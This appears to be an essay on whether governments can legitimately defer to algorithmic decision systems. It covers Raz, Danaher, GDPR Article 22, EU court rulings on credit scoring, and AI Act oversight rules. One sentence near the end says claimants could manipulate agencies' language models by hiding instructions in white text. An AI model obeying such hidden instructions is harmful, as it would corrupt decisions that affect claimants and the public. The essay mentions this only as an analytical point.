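Language models can introduce a contested aim that nobody chose. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Engel and two colleagues gave four models three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or give up one patient to save five, while the other three usually chose the sacrifice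 in both cases. The researchers then told the models to reason from moral duties, from consequences or from a mixture of the two. Gemini's answers changed readily, but Llama's hardly did. An official who asks a model to recommend a decision may therefore adopt a moral view that her ministry never approved and can't easily change.

An official can apply Raz's test to a system without knowing how it works, as long as she can compare its past predictions with what happened. She can do this for benefit fraud, where investigators can check the claims. It is much harder to check predictions that prisoners would reoffend if they never get the chance. A good record may also become a poor guide when circumstances change, for instance if a recession brings in claimants unlike those in the past data.

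Placani argues that passing the test gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which isn't the same as a reason to believe that it is. This weaker conclusion seems about right for software. An official can sensibly treat a reliable score as settling what she should believe without thinking that the software has a right to rule anyone.

### When to set the score aside

Even when a system is better than an official overall, always following it may not be best. Suppose an official has 100 files, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 are unusual. The software gets about 83% of the ordinary cases right but only 50% of the unusual ones, perhaps because few similar people appear in its past data. The official gets 65% of the ordinary cases right and 95% of the unusual ones. When she sets the software's score aside, she judges the case herself and may still agree with the software.

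| What the official does | Ordinary cases right (of 90) | Unusual cases right (of 10) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Judges every case herself | 58.5 | 9.5 | 68 |
| Judges only the unusual cases | 75 | 9.5 | 84.5 |
| Judges the unusual cases and 27 ordinary ones | 70.1 | 9.5 | 79.6 |

By judging only the unusual cases, she gets 4.5 more decisions right than the software would. In the last row, she also takes over 27 typical ordinary cases. She gets about 17.6 of them right (65% of 27), while the software would have got 22.5. She loses about five correct decisions this way, slightly more than she gained on the unusual cases, so she would have done better never to use her discretion.

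She doesn't need to be perfect at spotting unusual cases. Judging an unusual case herself gains her 0.45 correct decisions on average (0.95 − 0.5), and judging an ordinary one loses about 0.18 (0.833 − 0.65). If u is the share of the cases she takes over that are unusual, taking them over helps when

0.45u > 0.183(1 − u), which is the same as u > 29%

Only 10% of her files are unusual, so she has to be considerably better than chance at recognising them. In the last row of the table, 10 of the 37 cases she takes over (27%) are unusual, which is slightly too few. Research on bail decisions suggests that some judges can depart from scores selectively enough to improve outcomes, while others make them worse.

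Raz's test, applied to the whole job, compares the first two rows and favours the software, because 80 is more than 68. But the third row is better than either. Raz's defenders can say that the software has authority only over ordinary cases, since an authority's directives may replace only a limited set of reasons. That reply fits the numbers, but the official has to look at a file to find out whether it is ordinary, and by then she is already considering the facts she was supposed to leave to the score.

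*Against Deference to Authority* makes a related objection to Raz's account of law. It argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can still break, probably leads to better outcomes than refusing to consider competing reasons. Raz justifies authority by how well people act under it, so his own argument would then favour the habit. An official could follow scores in the same way, accepting them routinely but stopping when something in a file looks odd, though this works only if she has enough time to notice.

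An agency can make selective judgement easier by telling officials which cases the software handles badly. For example, it might send every claimant with foreign income to a caseworker if the software's data includes few such people. This would work better than urging officials to be sceptical in general, which could lead them to take over too many ordinary cases.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

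Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a brilliant investor whose friend spends on impulse. She cares about him and would manage his money better than he does, but this doesn't entitle her to take over his bank account. They conclude that accuracy, fairness and expertise can show that someone uses power well without showing why that person should have it.

Raz can explain this case. Running one's own finances plausibly matters more than running them well, so the investor fails Raz's independence condition. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) similarly replies to critics who think Raz's account allows authorities too much. It argues that the account does contain substantive limits on what authorities may decide, though Raz was reluctant and unclear about them.

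But the independence condition gives a welfare claimant little reason to object when software decides her claim. The software takes that decision from an official, not from her, and the official's independence is a poor reason to give her a worse decision. If she has a complaint about who decides, it must have some other basis.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority, which Darwall connects with accountability. If a woman would save more by doing whatever her accountant tells her, she has a good reason to do it. But that doesn't give the accountant standing to demand that she obey or to hold her to account if she buys a boat instead.

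Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test also fails to identify when a democratic government is legitimate. Suppose a town council passes a mediocre parking rule, and three traffic engineers privately write a better one. Drivers might get around more easily by following the engineers' rule, but they have to obey the council's. The engineers could persuade the council to adopt their version, or they could stand for election.

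This doesn't mean that an agency needs a new mandate for every tool. A tax office with the legal power to select returns for audit doesn't need a vote before it buys new spreadsheet software. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many users of automated systems already have legitimate power, but they are concerned about new power, such as the influence the company Northpointe gained over the detention of American defendants when courts began using its COMPAS risk scores. The state had held that power before, and nobody had authorised Northpointe to make policy decisions.

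Consent could justify some uses of such software, but a defendant can't take his case to a court that doesn't use it. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so if consent were the only source of legitimacy, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. The philosopher John Rawls proposed justifying basic political arrangements with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Such reasons might rule out jailing people because of their religion, but they probably can't settle the choice between System A and System B.

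Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over a decision even if they never agree. A parliament could debate how many harmless prisoners to hold to stop one reoffender. Legislators rarely discuss thresholds at that level of detail, and prisoners often can't vote, so in practice the influence would be far from equal. A threshold set this way would still have a better claim to legitimacy than one chosen by a software company.

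### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher raised a different objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people can take part in decisions. The word doesn't imply that machines have seized power, and he thinks an algocracy can have many good qualities.

Danaher modelled his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Suppose there are better and worse political outcomes, and some people are better at telling them apart. If good outcomes are what make government legitimate, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because he thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures in terms people can understand and accept. The knowledgeable may be unable to do that,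 even when they are right.

Danaher thinks the same problem arises when a government favours algorithms because they get better results:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Growing reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

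He distinguishes opacity from the more familiar worry that systems are hidden. A government hides a system when it collects people's data without telling them, and it can fix this by telling them. A system is opaque when people can't follow how it reaches its results, and publishing the code may not help. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book might sit beside a saucepan. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

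Danaher thinks a taxpayer must be able to examine and dispute the factors that a system uses to look for likely tax evaders. The taxpayer doesn't need to understand every calculation, but knowing the system's purpose isn't enough. He doubts that governments can easily make this possible, because companies protect their software as a trade secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program depends on many others.

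By this standard, the first premise counts against some predictive systems much more than others. The Basque police's published questions and points meet the standard fairly well, because a woman can see how many points an answer adds and argue that it should add more. Human judgement doesn't always meet it. Engel points out that a human brain is at least as hard to see into as a language model, although people have had thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another. A prisoner learns very little if a judge refuses to release him because he "seems dangerous", but he can ask her what she saw and respond, and she might change her mind.

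### Why Danaher doubts the obvious remedies

Danaher thinks it would be hard for governments to stop using opaque systems everywhere, and often a mistake. If a tax office has too few staff to find evasion without software, giving up the software means less money for schools and hospitals. He also takes seriously an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. Danaher accepts that software can reproduce such prejudice, as the Dutch benefits model later did by using nationality, but thinks careful designers might reduce it.

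He considers four ways to keep both the software and the public's role. The first is human review, but a reviewer can't assess what a system did if nobody understands it. If only specialists understand it, judges and citizens must take their word for it, and epistocracy replaces algocracy.

The second is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. This might make ordinary people as capable as today's experts, but it wouldn't let them follow a calculation over billions of data points. The third is to let citizens record what officials do, as officials record citizens. The recordings could show that an official was rude to a claimant, but not why the software gave the claimant a high score.

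Danaher's fourth remedy is to give each person an algorithmic assistant, which language models have since made much more realistic. A claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain a refusal letter. Danaher's doubts still apply, because the claimant depends on whoever built the chatbot, and it can't explain a fraud model it has no access to. He also mentions chess teams that pair people with computers, in which very strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. These players resemble the official who takes over 27 ordinary cases. Following the machine more closely would improve their results but not their understanding.

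Danaher suggests combining legal limits on opaque systems with helping people understand the ones that remain, but he isn't confident that this will work. He thinks legitimacy depends on both good results and fair procedures, so some loss of understanding could be acceptable if the results were good enough.

He may overstate how often the two conflict. Suppose an opaque system gets 12 of 100 claims wrong and a simpler one that gives reasons gets 15 wrong. If the reasons help 4 of those 15 claimants win an appeal, and none of the 12 can work out what to appeal against, the simpler system ends up with fewer wrong decisions, 11 instead of 12. This depends on claimants having the time and help to appeal, and with a large enough gap in accuracy, the opaque system would still leave fewer wrong decisions.

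### Is opacity a wrong in itself?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher's argument is oversimplified. Volkov accepts that opacity can remove legitimacy, but only because opaque government leads to further violations of the public's rights and of what decision-makers owe the public. He argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense. The standards for judging human governments would therefore apply less strongly to algorithmic ones, and critics of algocracy would need a new argument.

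Whether it is legitimate to defer to an opaque model seems to depend partly on whether the people affected can contest the decision. Suppose a tax office uses such a model to choose which returns its inspectors will read, and the inspectors then decide each case from the documents and explain their conclusions. A taxpayer can't learn why the model picked her, which is annoying, but she can contest everything that affects what she owes. This use doesn't seem clearly illegitimate if the model doesn't discriminate and the audit is a small burden. If an agency instead stops her benefit because of an equally opaque model and can't give a reason, she has nothing to contest, and that does seem clearly illegitimate.

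Danaher could reply that citizens have a right to understand decisions that the state enforces against them. Opacity would then violate that right directly, and little would remain of Volkov's distinction. Lazar argues something similar in a talk on explanation: with rare exceptions, people can exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act.

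This also changes who is owed the explanation. A claimant who wins her benefit may not care how the model works, but the agency acts on behalf of the public as well as her. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that opacity makes it harder for citizens to scrutinise state power and hold it to account. A journalist can't discover that an agency refuses too many disabled people if nobody can tell what its model responds to. Volkov could count this as a further wrong to the public, but opacity produces it even if every individual decision is correct.

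Some explanations don't solve this problem. An agency might tell a claimant that she would have received the benefit if her income had been €50 lower. That may help her with her next application, but she still won't know whether the income limit is fair or how the agency treats other people. Pamuk thinks that such explanations and broader transparency are supposed to empower people but can leave them dependent on experts or officials.

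The second part of Volkov's reply is weaker when applied to ordinary government agencies. An agency can owe a claimant reasons even if the software it uses can't, just as a minister who decided benefit claims by tossing a coin would still owe claimants reasons. Volkov's question concerns a political system in which an algorithm oversees government as a whole, where it might be harder to find anyone to hold responsible. But the people who installed the algorithm, or who could switch it off and don't, would still owe the public a justification.

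### Places where officials can say no

The legal scholar Michael Livermore might still worry about an agency's system even if it were accurate, understandable and backed by a clear legal mandate. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials object to orders, judges block them, and administrators demand reasons or work slowly on policies they oppose. This is inefficient, but it makes hasty or tyrannical decisions harder for a government to carry out.

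Livermore reserves "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, a narrower use than Danaher's. He uses "algoarchy" for systems that have removed the places where people could resist. Having a person approve each decision doesn't prevent an algoarchy, because someone clicking "approve" alone in a cubicle has nobody to argue with. People in an institution need to be able to disagree with one another and with their superiors, and they need to do so fairly often.

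A table of right and wrong decisions leaves out one benefit of human officials, which is that they can refuse an order. The table depends on a prior judgment about what counts as a right decision, but an official who resists an order may be rejecting its aim. If a government told its welfare agency to cut off political opponents, accurate software would find them faster than caseworkers could and would carry out the order. A caseworker might refuse, even if she had never used her discretion in normal times.

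But officials can also resist good policies. A police force might quietly ignore a law that protects women from violent husbands, and software that removed its discretion would make it more just. Livermore gives the example of Albania, whose government announced that an AI avatar would select all its supplier contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible because corruption is a recognised problem there. But software that stops officials from steering contracts to their cousins may also stop them from steering contracts to communities that the ruling coalition has neglected.

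Human institutions don't guarantee resistance either. The Dutch tax authority failed to act on its own legal adviser's warning. Livermore is probably right that a government should keep places where people can object, but those places need some power to change the outcome.

### Correct, answerable and entitled

Engel separates legitimacy as a moral standard from legitimacy as a belief people hold, and political scientists have divided the second kind further. A government has input legitimacy when its power comes from the people, for instance through elections. It has output legitimacy when it solves problems. Throughput legitimacy concerns how it makes and applies its rules. An accurate decision system mostly adds to output legitimacy.

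People may value input partly because they expect it to improve output. Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale tested this in a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to charity. Participants could pay extra for a say in which charity received the money. They paid more, and evaded less tax, when their say was greater. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose charities they found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly so they could send the money where they wanted. If welfare claimants are similar, many might accept a system that gave them no say but reliably paid what they thought was fair.

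People's acceptance of the system doesn't make it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people are less inclined to question an institution once it becomes part of daily life, and that software can look objective when it isn't. Public contentment is still some evidence of legitimacy, particularly if people know how the system performs and can easily object.

Engel also suggests that software could help an agency enforce a rule evenly, instead of catching only some of the people who break it, and could let lawmakers write much more detailed rules, which would leave officials with less to decide. When agencies use language models to read applications, claimants may try to manipulate the models, for example by hiding an instruction in white text on a white page. Engel concludes that AI does not by itself make a government legitimate or illegitimate, and that "it depends" on how the government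 uses it.

To see what legitimacy depends on, it helps to separate three complaints a claimant might make. She might say that the decision was wrong, that nobody would explain it or listen to her reply, or that whoever made it had no right to. An agency could answer the first with better software, but it could answer the second only by having someone give her reasons and reconsider the decision in light of her reply. Answering the third requires authority from a source entitled to grant it. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, requires a statute authorizing any interference with freedom or property, and officials whose appointments trace back to parliament.

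A decision can meet any of these standards without meeting the others. A vigilante may catch the right burglar, explain exactly how he knew and be willing to answer for what he did, but he still has no right to punish anyone. A judge with the right to pass sentence may give careful reasons and still be wrong.

Someone with the right to decide can sometimes legitimately defer to a system that decides better, much as a judge can accept a fingerprint match. Deferring is easiest to defend when people with the authority to do so have set the aim, the system has a track record on similar cases, and someone can answer for the result. Each of these conditions matters more when the decision is harder to reverse.

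In Spain, a woman whom the police rate as low risk would have trouble arguing that they had no right to assess her, because parliament passed the law on gender violence and the ministry that runs the police wrote the protocol. She has a better case that nobody can fully explain her rating. The exact formula of VioGén, the system that calculates it, is secret, so an officer can tell her which answers went into the form but not how much each one counted.

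## Can laws that require a human decision keep authority with people?

European law restricts decisions that software makes alone, but it has fewer rules for decisions that a person signs, as a police officer does with VioGén. The main restriction, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example is a website that automatically refuses someone a loan.

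An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her rights, or if she has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. Suppose a welfare agency's software refuses 1,000 claims a month. If the refusals go out automatically, the agency will normally need a law that allows this. If an employee clicks "confirm" on each one, the agency can argue that the article doesn't apply. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the rule, so it may encourage agencies to have employees approve decisions without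 reviewing them.

Data protection authorities have tried to close the gap with guidance that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". That rules out an employee who only clicks to approve. How the guidance applies to people like the Polish job-centre clerks, who interviewed each person and could change any profile but almost never did, is less clear.

### When the score is the decision

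SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. But it refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

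The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to credit scoring. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

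The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it wouldn't have made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

SCHUFA had pointed to the lenders' formal authority, but the judges looked at what determined the outcome in practice. Under their reasoning, a bank employee's signature on the refusal seems not to matter, because the score counts as the decision and no human took part in calculating it.

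The ruling allows credit scoring in Germany, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law provided such an exception. The court seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

The ruling's reach depends on what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' behavior. As with VioGén's 95% acceptance rate, a high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants doesn't by itself show that a bank's staff are following the score, since they may be finding the same unpaid debts that lowered it. A court would need to know how the bank treats applicants with similar finances but different scores.

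The judgment also concerned a case in which one company scored people and another made the decisions. A welfare agency that does both already has the information a claimant needs, so the judges' worry about missing explanations applies less to it. But their broad reading of "decision" doesn't require two organisations, so a claimant could argue that the agency's own score had determined the outcome of her case before the official signed, a question the judgment leaves open.

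### A right to an explanation

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet explained to her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which seemed to contradict its assessment.

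She won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and that dispute also reached the CJEU. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because people need to understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision.

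The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that one suitable way to explain a decision is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. She might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years. Pamuk's objection to such explanations applies here, since the customer still wouldn't know whether it was fair to count her address at all. But if the company had the wrong date, she could at least show that it was wrong.

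She also has to be able to trust the explanation. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, she could have checked the company's explanation herself. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. A national law can't automatically exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

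This right doesn't help everyone assessed by a secret formula. The judgment interprets the GDPR, but police work falls under a separate EU directive with similar restrictions, so the judgment doesn't directly entitle a Spanish woman to VioGén's weights. The GDPR also guarantees this information only for automated decisions as defined in Article 22. An agency can therefore avoid both the restriction and this duty to explain by giving an official a real part in the decision, even though the claimant may understand her refusal no better.

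### What people get when they ask for their data

*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, a study in the Weizenbaum Journal, followed 47 master's students who used their GDPR right of access in 2020. Each student asked one of eight platforms, including Facebook, Spotify and Tinder, for the data it held on them. They kept diaries about what they received, listed what the platform had inferred about them, and wrote down what they would need in order to have some control. In the study's survey, 77% said they had never made such a request before.

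The researchers sorted 159 of these needs into being able to see, to understand and to act. The requests helped most with seeing. Students often got raw files in an unfamiliar format with no explanation, and 68% wanted to know how the platform made its automated decisions. A student who found a wrong inference in the profile her request revealed generally had no power to reject it, much as Rouvroy expected of tools that let people inspect their data.

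These students were taking a course on data and privacy, and the researchers helped them, so most people would probably get less from a request. The study recorded what students wanted but didn't test whether any of them could get a decision changed. It also predates the two credit judgments, which give people a stronger claim to an explanation.

People can achieve more when they use the right together or go to court. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The Austrian customer's dispute over a €10 phone contract led to a right for people throughout the EU, though this took more than five years after her first victory in court.

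The EU may change these rights. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of early December 2026, the amendments are not law, so Article 22 applies in its original form. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute who studied the Commission's proposal think it would weaken workers' data rights.

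### The British version

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

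This closes part of the gap, because a decision no longer escapes the rules when an employee merely clicks "confirm". But the same Act lets software make many more decisions alone. A local council in the EU needs one of the three exceptions to let software allocate garages, while a British council doesn't, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The older, stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records, so they would still cover most disability claims.

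British law therefore now defines human involvement more clearly but requires it less often. Much of the protection comes after the decision, when the person affected must notice a problem and ask for a review. Green argues that many people lack the knowledge or means to do this, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they succeed.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act starts from the assumption that people will work alongside the software. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, public services, policing and the courts. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to:

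- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system.

The power to reverse an output could conflict with Spain's rule that officers can't lower the risk level VioGén assigns to a woman. If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system, the ministry would have to explain why it is appropriate to let officers only raise the level. It could answer that the rule protects women from careless officers, and the law's qualifying words might allow this.

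On automation bias, the article requires only that a company enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. It doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. Research that Green cites found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. This isn't very surprising, since an official can know that people over-trust software without knowing which scores are wrong.

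For systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would accept half of all false matches, a quarter get through when they judge independently, but half get through when the second person trusts the first, the same as with one reviewer. The article also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where a second check is disproportionate under the law, and a false match can be especially damaging in these fields.

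The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare while the technical standards are unfinished.

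The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it changed some of the rules around it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can limit the article's requirements for AI in certain products if other EU law protects people equally well. Hiring software of a type already on the market by December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. Employers and suppliers must take measures to help staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

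### Can the overseer do the job?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted or regulated solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that all three approaches depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, an assumption that few policymakers have checked.

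Much of his evidence has already been described here, such as experiments on automation bias and evidence that judges' overrides make decisions harsher. He adds that police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they were correct. Explanations don't reliably help, and in several experiments, people who saw one trusted the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

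Green also thinks the task is unreasonable. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Staff can sometimes do this, because an official may know something the software doesn't. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. His conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms seems right as a default assumption, especially when predictions are hard to check, but too strong as a rule for every office.

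Green's second criticism is that a human reviewer can make a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any.

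The reviewer can also take the blame for the system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers did investigate badly, since a match that unreliable is at best a lead. But the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such matches, and Green thinks they bear more of the responsibility than the officers.

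### Making the institution justify the system

Green wants agencies to justify using the software in the first place, not to remove the human and let it run. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, however accurate the software is. Green would ban police use of facial recognition on these grounds. If the use is acceptable, the agency would consider how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

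| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination works. Researchers could first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the officials who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring those officials afterwards. Before adopting VioGén, for example, the Spanish ministry would have had to give officers some cases with wrong scores and count how many they corrected.

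The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting. At the national level, Green suggests adapting the American procedure in which agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain how they took those comments into account.

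This proposal focuses on the people with effective authority, who choose the target, the threshold and the number of staff. It would also have forced someone to defend the Dutch model's use of nationality before the model scored any parents. But the councillors could become a rubber stamp too, since they may have little time and no expertise, and will probably depend on the agency for most of their information.

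A stronger reply is that approval in advance can't take account of the facts of a particular case. Suppose a council approves a system that decides 100,000 claims and is right 95% of the time. About 5,000 people will get the wrong decision, even though the system passed every test. One of them may be the woman whose sister lent her money, and no public meeting could have considered her loan. The researcher Reuben Binns argues that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions and context. Green cites this argument, and in his table he leaves many such decisions to people.

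Individual complaints can also expose faults that an advance review would miss. The Austrian customer discovered that the score the company gave her didn't match how it had treated her. A regulator who had approved the company's method on paper might never have noticed this. An agency therefore has good reason to use both checks, and Green's evidence mainly counts against using individual complaints as an excuse to skip advance review.

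### Safeguards for human judgement

An official who fears blame needs a different remedy from one who has no time or who saw the score too early. An agency could protect her from discipline for any decision she can give sensible reasons for, whether or not she followed the score. This would be better than protecting only overrides, which would make it safest for officials to override at the slightest doubt. Nobody seems to have tested the broader protection in a working agency. The American surveys about blame measured public opinion, which may have little influence on a supervisor.

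Some agencies make it harder to override an algorithm. Allegheny County's child-welfare department requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval, a practice that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. Even so, its staff caught many errors, so extra work doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with the algorithm.

Asking officials to record a judgement before they see the score, so that they start from the file instead of a default, has better support. Green cites two studies in which this kind of prompt improved people's decisions with an algorithm. An agency would have to give officials time for it. Otherwise, an official with forty files could write "medium risk" on every form in a few seconds and then copy the score, and the records would look as if she had thought about each case and changed her mind.

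Publishing override rates would make it harder for an agency to hide that its staff approve the software's output without reviewing it. Some regulators' guidance goes further and treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. That could do harm when the software is accurate. Suppose it gets 20 of 1,000 scores wrong, and the agency tells staff to override at least 100 to show that they are involved. Even if they find all 20 errors, they will have to override 80 correct scores. An agency should publish its override rate together with how many deliberately planted errors its staff caught. Green also suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities.

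If people can appeal to someone who hasn't seen the score, the score can't directly influence the second decision. Direct tests of this in public agencies are hard to find, but the evidence for having people judge before they see a score suggests that it should help. It only helps those who appeal, though. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, one in ten appeals, and the reviewer corrects eight mistakes in ten, only 80 people get their money. Automatically sending every refusal to such a reviewer would correct 800 mistakes, but it would take far more staff, and the agency may have bought the software to avoid hiring them.

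The reviewer also needs a file that the score hasn't shaped. If the first official looked only for evidence of fraud because the software had flagged the claimant, hiding the score from the reviewer won't supply the evidence that the official didn't look for. The claimant has to be able to add evidence, and the reviewer needs the power to act on it. A Dutch reviewer who had never seen a risk score would still have faced the all-or-nothing repayment rule.
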